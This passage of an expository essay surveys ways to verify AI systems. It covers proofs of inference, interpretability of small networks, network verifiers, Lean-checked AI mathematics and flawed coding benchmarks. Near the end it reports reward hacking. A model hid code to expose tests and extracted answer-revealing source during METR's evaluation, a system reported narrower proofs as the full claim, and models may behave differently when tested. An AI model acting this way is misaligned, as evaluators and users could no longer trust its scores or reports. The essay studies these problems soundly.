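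*DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs of a 2,000-token answer. This seems too pessimistic, because a company should have to commit to fixed weights only once, and a single pass over a finished text can cover hundreds of tokens. Even so, two minutes is a long time to wait for the proof of an answer that took a few seconds to produce.

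Checking a proof is much faster than producing it. For the smaller LLaMA-2 network, zkLLM's proof is 183 kilobytes, and the customer can check it in 2.36 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a faster method, in which the company commits to every intermediate value in the run and reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12, but the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes. It is also weaker evidence than a proof that covers every step, because the customer sees only a sample of the calculation.

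All these systems prove that a particular network produced a particular output, not that the output is true. They could expose a substituted network or a faulty processor like those at Google. But if somebody applied one to the earlier machine that prints "prime" for 91, the proof would correctly show that the machine had followed its program. The factors 7 and 13 would be more useful to a customer who wants to know whether 91 is prime.

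## Small neural networks whose workings were read

Researchers have worked out from the weights how a few small networks find their answers, and in one case they used that understanding to prove a result about the network's accuracy. Proving that a particular network produced an answer doesn't explain how it found that answer.

A neural network is a long calculation. It represents its input as a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with 0. It then does the same with the results, usually many times. The weights are set by a training program rather than a person. The program starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little until the network's answers fit a set of examples.

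People can read ordinary code because a programmer wrote each line for a purpose. The code that runs a neural network is also short and clear, but it mostly multiplies and adds, and it would look much the same whether the network added numbers or recognised cats. The weights determine which of these the network does, and they come without any explanation.

### Adding on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has about 226,000 weights and adds two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. For each pair, the network scores every number from 0 to 112 and outputs the one with the highest score.

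The network adds by rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. If you start at 100 and move 50 marks further, you pass the top and stop at 37. The network represents a number *a* by its position on such a dial, which it stores as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle for one step. It then finds the position of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
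- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A third identity gives the score for each possible answer *c*:

- cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. The network uses five dials, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. A single dial would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. On the first dial, eight steps cover 112 marks, almost a full turn, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.99 on the second dial. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

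The identities hold for all angles, so a machine that followed this method exactly would be right on every pair. The network follows it only approximately, and Nanda and colleagues had to show that it uses the method at all. They found that its weights and intermediate values rise and fall in regular waves, and that the formula for the scores accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in its actual scores. In its middle layer, 433 of the 512 neurons (units that each compute one sum) closely match simple combinations of sines and cosines from a single dial.

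A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so the researchers also altered the calculation to see how the answers changed. Removing the five dials' frequencies from the network's scores reduced its accuracy to that of guessing, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the 433 neurons with the matching formulas, the network made no additional mistakes. These results are strong evidence for their account but not proof, and 79 neurons remain less well explained.

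Nanda and colleagues ran the network on all 12,769 pairs, so they could tell that its answers were right without this account of its workings. Its average loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the right answers, was about 0.00000024. A single wrong answer among the pairs it had not seen in training would have made that figure more than 300 times higher.

Reading the network did reveal progress during training that a count of right answers had missed. The network quickly memorised its examples but did badly on new pairs until about the 10,000th pass through the examples, when its accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five dials and found that the method had been developing gradually since about the 1,400th pass, although a tester who counted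 right answers would have seen almost no change for some 8,000 passes.

### Two methods with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them used a different method from the one Nanda's group had found. They call the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 and the point halfway between 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2 from the centre. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and the halfway point of every such pair is on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the point is on.

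This fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. On a clock, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, so the halfway point can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the signal from the pairs closest to opposite is less than 3 per cent as strong as the signal from two equal numbers. The networks make up for this by using several circles, with different pairs nearly opposite on each.

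Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by removing circles. A Pizza network was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs with one circle left and 91.4 per cent with three. A Clock network with three circles was right on all of them. Zhong and colleagues could also influence which method a network learned. The Clock method multiplies using attention, a step in transformers that combines information from different parts of the input in proportions the network calculates. When they weakened attention by making these proportions more equal, training tended to produce Pizza networks.

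Both methods can reach perfect accuracy, and there are only 3,481 input pairs to check, so someone who only wants sums modulo 59 has no reason to care which one a network uses. Peirce would have said the same about the wheels of a logic machine. The method matters to an engineer who wants to make the network smaller, because removing the same number of circles can leave one network perfectly accurate and make the other unreliable.

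Reading one network may not remove the need to read the next, because networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others reached perfect accuracy with lines, more complicated curves and other arrangements, which they left for later study. Among transformers with two to four layers, between 6 and 12 per cent used circles.

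Later researchers have looked for what these methods have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract description of them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in a very different network, which generates images and adds numbers shown as pictures. But even if every such network fits one abstract description, an engineer who wants to remove part of a particular network still needs to know that network's details.

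### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of this kind to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with 8,320 weights, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

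All the networks worked in much the same way. The attention step gives larger numbers more weight, and the network then copies whatever has the most weight. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 62, 62, 62, 63, for example, the 63 gets about 53 per cent of the weight, narrowly more than the three 62s combined, so the network copies 63. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

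Gross and colleagues turned this description into a guarantee by proving that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights gives a figure no higher than the network's true accuracy. They then ran the calculation on each of their networks. The guarantee has to cover the parts of the network that the description leaves out. Nanda's group had removed such parts to see what happened, but Gross and colleagues assumed that these parts lowered the accuracy as much as they could.

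Their first proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 9, 40, 25, 17. The network has to pick out 40, and 9 and 25 could each push it towards a wrong answer. The average of their two effects can't be worse than the worse of the two. Now consider the inputs that end in 17 and contain only 40, 17 and either 9 or 25. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The computation needed grows with the cube of the number of symbols, so they call this the cubic proof.

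They shortened the proof further by using more of the description. Attention to a number depends mainly on its size, so they could treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and always assume the worst case in that group.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy established, averaged over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2^47 | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic proof | 2^25 | at least 95.3% |
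| Shorter proof | 2^21 | at least 70.2% |
| Shorter proof without one refinement | 2^21 | at least 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only how much people can prove about them changes. Shorter proofs establish less because they treat parts of the network separately. For example, one part might add 5 to the right answer's score when the last number is large and subtract 5 when it is small, while another part does the opposite, so the two always cancel out. A proof that treats them separately must allow for both subtracting 5 at once, a loss of 10 that can never happen. The refinement in the table avoids some of this overestimate by moving the predictable part of one effect into the other before finding the worst case.

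A better explanation reduces the loss. Networks whose attention matched the description more closely tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same length, so Gross and colleagues suggest using the guarantee to measure how well people understand a network. This seems a more demanding test than Nanda's experiments, because a pattern that merely looks right doesn't raise the guarantee. The test can also be too strict. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several tables of weights separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious problem for networks with many layers.

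### When every input can be tried

Sixty-four symbols in four positions give 16,777,216 inputs. Running a network on all of them takes 2^47 operations, which a computer that does 100 billion a second can finish in less than half an hour. This gives the exact accuracy and a list of every mistake, and it requires no knowledge of attention. For this task, reading the network was an experiment in method, and exhaustive checking could provide everything the user gained from it.

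With 20 numbers instead of four, the same computer would need about 10^26 years to run every input. The cubic proof still takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent across the networks trained for that task. Inspection therefore provides a guarantee about accuracy over all possible inputs that nobody could obtain by trying them all.

Random testing, however, gives a better estimate of average accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimated from a sample that accuracy for 20 numbers was about 99.5 per cent. Testing a million random inputs would estimate a network's accuracy to within 0.3 percentage points, with less than one chance in 10 million of a larger error. If the user's inputs will also be random, this estimate is more useful than a certain but much lower figure.

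The proof has an advantage when inputs are not random. Non-random inputs were the main difficulty in predicting how often a Pentium user would see a wrong quotient. The calculation decides for each group of inputs whether the network must be right, so it can give a guarantee for any mixture of those groups. But more than a tenth of the inputs have no guarantee, and a user whose inputs are all among them learns nothing from the proof.

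The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can account for rounding, but they did not apply them. They say it is an open question whether their approach will work for larger networks, because that depends on whether people can understand those networks well enough.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers had by then extended such proofs to networks that do modular addition and related operations, but still wrote them by hand, which is the main obstacle to extending them to larger networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check exact claims about small parts of transformers, and explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models. Its main lesson is that building a network that people can verify can be easier than finding a verifiable explanation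 of an existing one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers usually study a mechanism on one input at a time, with no guarantee that it works the same way on similar inputs. Their method starts from a finding about attention on one input and certifies statements that hold for every change to that input within fixed limits.

### Verifying networks that nobody has read

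Engineers can also prove facts about a network without understanding its method. They give its weights and a specification to a program called a verifier, which tries to prove that the specification holds or find a counterexample. A typical specification requires that the network's label for a given photograph stay the same however each pixel's brightness changes within a small limit. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, but verification can still take far too long.

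A simple verifier calculates the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron subtracts one value from another, and both lie between 0 and 1. The verifier has to allow for any result from −1 to 1, even if both values are copies of the same input and the true result is always 0. Splitting the input's range in half and treating each half separately narrows the calculated range to between −0.5 and 0.5. Further splits narrow it more, but each one adds computation. The best verifiers also track how values depend on each other, and split only where necessary.

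Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that 8 teams took part that year, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving that the specification held in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

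The largest network in the competition classifies images and has 138 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as the smaller of the LLaMA-2 language models mentioned earlier. Only 18 of the problems involve it, and many of the other networks are tiny. One that helps aircraft avoid collisions has about 13,000 weights and five inputs.

The success rate also depends on which problems people submit. One contributor trained image classifiers to be easy to certify and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. The table shows the results for three networks that sort small photographs into ten categories.

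| Network | Largest change per pixel, on a scale of 255 | Images labelled correctly | Correct label proved stable | No verdict in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wider network labeled more images correctly than the standard one, but the verifier certified fewer of its labels, at least partly because it ran out of time more than twice as often. As with the proofs about the largest number, a verifier can certify few labels because of the limits of the proof as well as faults in the network.

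These guarantees are also narrower than those of Gross and colleagues. A proof that a photograph's label is stable covers only slight variations of that photograph. The specification requires only that the label stay the same, so the verifier would also certify a wrong label that never changes. People know the network's label is right only because someone labelled the original photograph.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 programs. The counts ranged from one for the winner to 955 for Agate, a new program whose developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But there is no comparable check when a verifier reports that a specification holds, so a mistake may go unnoticed unless another verifier finds a counterexample.

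One set of problems is designed to catch such mistakes by using networks built from logical formulas already known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Each network can produce a certain output only if its formula is satisfiable. The construction also shows that verifying networks is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, so some true specifications probably have no short certificate of any kind.

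Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second in 2026. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong verdicts from it. For 1,947 of them, it reported that the specification held, but the competition didn't require a proof that a separate checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, while the SAT Competition already requires them from solvers in its main track.

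## Mathematical proofs written by AI systems

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems by writing formal proofs in Lean. A companion program solved a geometry problem, and together they earned a silver medallist's score. Lean checked every step of AlphaProof's proofs, so they could be verified even though nobody could explain from the network's weights how it had found them. Other AI systems write their proofs in ordinary prose, which proof checkers such as Lean cannot check.

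### How AlphaProof finds a proof

At each point in a proof, Lean tracks the available facts and the goal, which is the statement that remains to be proved. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The facts are *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, and the goal is that *a* + *b* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.

1. The network proposes *k* = *mn*. Lean substitutes this and returns the new goal 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*. This is false for most numbers, so no further step can complete the proof.
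2. The search goes back, and the network proposes *k* = *m* + *n*. The new goal is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
3. The network proposes one of Lean's routines for simplifying algebra. The routine proves the goal, and nothing is left to do.

A real problem may need hundreds of such steps with many options at each, so the network also estimates which unfinished proofs are most promising. According to DeepMind's 2025 article in *Nature*, the network learned to do this by attempting millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean, and the training program reinforced the steps that led to accepted proofs. A bad translation did little harm at this stage, because the resulting problem was still useful practice. For the olympiad, people translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

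If training had gone badly, the network might never finish a proof, but like any other faulty search program, it could not get a false theorem past a sound kernel. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues treat the unreliability of language models as a reason to have them write formal proofs.

Kernels occasionally have bugs, which people rarely trigger by accident. A program that tries millions of odd proofs and keeps whatever Lean accepts is more likely to trigger one, so a second, independent kernel is more valuable for checking its proofs. Users also have to check what a proof assumes. Lean lets authors mark a gap with "sorry" and compile the rest. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) therefore recommends listing the axioms behind every machine-written proof instead of relying on successful compilation.

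### Right answers with faulty proofs

A language model can reach a right answer by a faulty method, like the earlier machine that classified both 97 and 91 as prime, when only 97 is. Most early tests of mathematical ability in language models graded only final answers, so they could not detect such faults.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, before the solutions could have entered the models' training data. Expert graders marked each whole solution out of 7. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter of the marks, and all the others earned less than 5 per cent, though the models generally claimed to have solved the problems. When other language models graded the same proofs, they awarded up to twenty times as many marks as the human experts.

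Those scores were out of date by July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model wrote its proofs in prose, without tools, and former medallists graded them. OpenAI arranged that grading itself, but Google DeepMind reached the same score that month, and the contest's own coordinators graded its solutions.

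Olympiad problems come with known solutions and marking schemes, which research problems lack. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, whose creators had solved them but not published the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness in such specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts rejected one attempt in which OpenAI had been confident, and that after hearing from experts the company considered at least five of the ten likely to be correct.

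### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to the company's notes on the collection, about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain mistakes and promised to correct them quickly, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

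The first corrections came a day after the release, when OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company credited its own internal audit with finding the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, instead reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

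Three withdrawals out of 722 do not give an error rate, because few of the manuscripts had been read carefully by then. Some are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

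Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The company had posed about 4,000 and instructed the model to present a full solution even if a problem was considered open. The failures matter a good deal when judging a result proved in prose, but not one with a Lean proof. Suppose the model wrote a plausible but faulty argument for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it did not solve, and a reviewer mistakenly passed one in a hundred. That would add 36 false results to the collection, about one for every ten real ones.

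### How well people and programs referee prose

Human referees report mistakes that are not there, as well as missing real ones, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 reviews, collected by the Sienickis' own project, of ten results that OpenAI had published in August. In an early review, one reviewer wrote that a proof in quantum information had success and failure reversed. The reviewer was working from text extracted from a PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the original formula was correct, so the project withdrew the objection.

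No reviewer reported a confirmed error in a main result. The reviews varied in depth, and two reviewers of the same chapter disagreed about whether it needed minor or major revision. The stricter one had not found a mistake but thought that several steps were too compressed for anyone to check independently.

Programs now referee proofs much better than those in *Proof or Bluff?* did, though their record is uneven. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a refereeing system that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found an error affecting three places in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years. Twelve earlier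 rounds of checks by leading models had found nothing wrong with the draft. Twelve favourable reports may be little better evidence than one, since similar models are likely to overlook the same things.

These cases show that OSVerify can find mistakes that others miss, but not how many it misses or how often it objects to a sound proof. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) gives some evidence about unfounded objections. Two experts examined all 29 errors that a model had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the model had compared the proof with a longer one by a human author and objected that the AI-written proof left out a case, which the theorem did not include. An expert can check a reported error by looking at one step, but has to check the whole proof to confirm a favourable report.

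*KAPPA* (2026) combines the two approaches by having language models translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean step by step. On four papers with answers prepared in advance, 17 of its 19 verdicts matched those answers, and in one of the other two cases the verdict turned out to be better than the prepared answer. It also found the known errors in three published papers whose corrections it had not seen. The same model working alone with Lean found those errors too, but it missed other problems and sometimes proved a narrower statement than the paper's while reporting the paper's statement as proved. Lean accepted those narrower proofs, so its acceptance did not rule out a false report.

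### A Lean proof beside a different prose proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down after starting from a smooth flow. Its model worked on the solution for about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The company published a paper with a Lean proof, which readers took as evidence that the paper was right.

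Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that a written proof and its AI-generated Lean translation may not match. Their example is a school-level theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The factorisation is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean's acceptance of this proof shows that the theorem is true, but the original proof is still wrong.

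The Navier–Stokes discrepancies are more technical. According to one lemma in the paper, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of one function is enough to control another function and its first *m* derivatives. The closest Lean result requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker. An estimate of the effect of pressure also has a different formula and a substantially different proof in Lean. Bastounis and his co-authors claim only that the Lean proof does not support the paper's versions, not that those versions are false.

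Such mismatches are expected if a system stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem, because it can work around a faulty step in the prose without reporting it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two separate proofs. A mathematician can rely on the Lean version for the final theorem, but has to check the paper's argument herself before using the lemma about *m* + 4 derivatives in her own work.

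### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A reader who ignores the prose proof still has to know which theorem Lean has checked. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements". The same problem arises when someone translates a question into clauses for a satisfiability solver, but it is harder in research mathematics, where definitions are far more complicated than a² + b² = c².

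In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean within hours. Paul Erdős had stated the problem, which concerns sums of powers, in three papers, but he left out a condition in two of them. Without that condition the problem follows from a known result, and Aristotle proved this easier version. The Lean statement matched the published wording but not the question Erdős had meant to ask.

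A similar dispute arose over a much larger claim in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists in a precise sense. OpenAI described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved only "weak existence", in which a sequence of approximations has some limit but the limit may lack the properties that physicists need. The official description of the problem states that this is not enough without further results about the limit. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole announcement, but readers can check this objection against the official text. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that a committee of physicists had assessed the proof, mainly by checking that the Lean statements agreed with the claims in the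 manuscript. That check could not show whether those claims answered the prize question.

A small slip can also make a statement wrong. "Every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "one key opens every lock", although only the order of lock and key has changed. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a mistake of this form in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely equal balls can fill space. The formal theorem let a constant depend on the arrangement of the balls, but the intended theorem required one constant for all arrangements.

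Researchers have audited collections of formal statements to find out how common such mistakes are. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. After they had reviewed each translation in depth, two AI models found errors in 11 of the 50. For seven other papers, the translation was sound but the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. For example, one theorem gave a quantity that is always positive an upper bound containing the factor log *ℓ*, which is 0 when *ℓ* is 1.

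Although these translators were careful, about a fifth of their statements still contained mistakes after human review. Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, had needed 511 corrections by October 2026. As with Gonthier's definitions, the most harmful errors make a statement too easy to prove, because a proof then passes and looks like a success. If a mistake makes a statement false, an AI system may expose it by proving its negation. A system that tries thousands of open problems is especially likely to solve the ones that a mistake has made easy.

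### Reading the statement instead of the proof

The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 and found 20.6 megabytes of proofs but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip more than 99 per cent of the text. An expert still needs to check the rest, because the statements rely on 218 definitions written for these results rather than ones that mathematicians had already reviewed in Lean's main library. OpenAI's files listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that another AI system had done the reviewing.

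One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them. A critic soon claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi, who work in consultancy and at a business school and take no side on the mathematics, argue that an auditor could not settle this by reading the statement alone, because the dispute concerned how the proof had established the property. Their argument seems wrong, because by their own account the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If a lemma did not apply to these groups, the kernel would have rejected the step that used it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that another researcher, working separately with AI assistance, has since found a different counterexample to the conjecture.

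The same statement also requires property (T), which raises a better question because the Lean files define it using only spaces of a limited size. Kallel and El Louadi point out that this restriction may be harmless, but the kernel cannot check whether it is. An expert has to compare the definition with the one in Connes's conjecture.

They also argue that no machine could ever take over this comparison. Checking formally that a statement matches an informal question requires a formal version of the question, and someone must then judge whether that version is right. The argument is persuasive about certification, but a machine can still find mismatches, as the AI models did in 11 translations that mathematicians had already approved. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but like Rice's theorem, this result leaves open how much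 an algorithm can do in particular cases.

Acceptance by Lean's kernel establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and the axioms the proof uses, whether the proof came from a mathematician, AlphaProof, or a model that nobody outside OpenAI has been able to examine. It gives no evidence about how the proof was found. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is interesting and whether it answers the question people were asking.

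People can thoroughly check whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem with a limited amount of work. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem used in a famous result about questioning machines that share quantum entanglement. One of the mathematicians behind the original theorem then joined the project team in reading the final statement. They traced every definition it uses down to Lean's basic terms, looking for a weakened conclusion or an extra assumption, and relied on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

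## Language models whose answers carry no proof

When someone asks a language model whether a headache needs a doctor, or why a program keeps crashing, there is usually no exact specification to check the answer against. AI systems can write formal proofs for some mathematical questions, but no proof checker can verify medical advice. The user can find out how well the model has done on tests, read the reasoning it wrote before its answer, or rely on researchers who have examined its internal calculations.

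### Tests that reject correct repairs

Code is well suited to testing because a tester can run it. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, is a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the program as it stood at the time, and must repair the code. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the fault is gone and the rest of the program still works. These tests serve in place of a specification, but programmers originally wrote them to accompany one particular repair.

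OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One description specified a single change to a mathematical routine, but the tests covered three, because the original programmer had fixed three faults at once.

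The 82 problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that failed only these would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Much of the gap between that score and 100 per cent may therefore be due to the tests.

But models also passed tests they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the problem description did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the problems or their official fixes, so part of the benchmark was in each model's training data.

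Because flawed tests lower a model's score and memorised repairs raise it, the total can look reasonable and still be a poor guide to how the model would handle a new fault. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was more likely to reveal tests that reject good repairs than tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The news site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems.

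### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

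| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. More trials would narrow the confidence intervals but not settle which row to use. An employer who wants the work done properly should count cheating as failure, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR instead relied on other test results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

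Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently during the test. Even a sound benchmark is a small sample, so it can miss rare errors, as the Pentium's users did.

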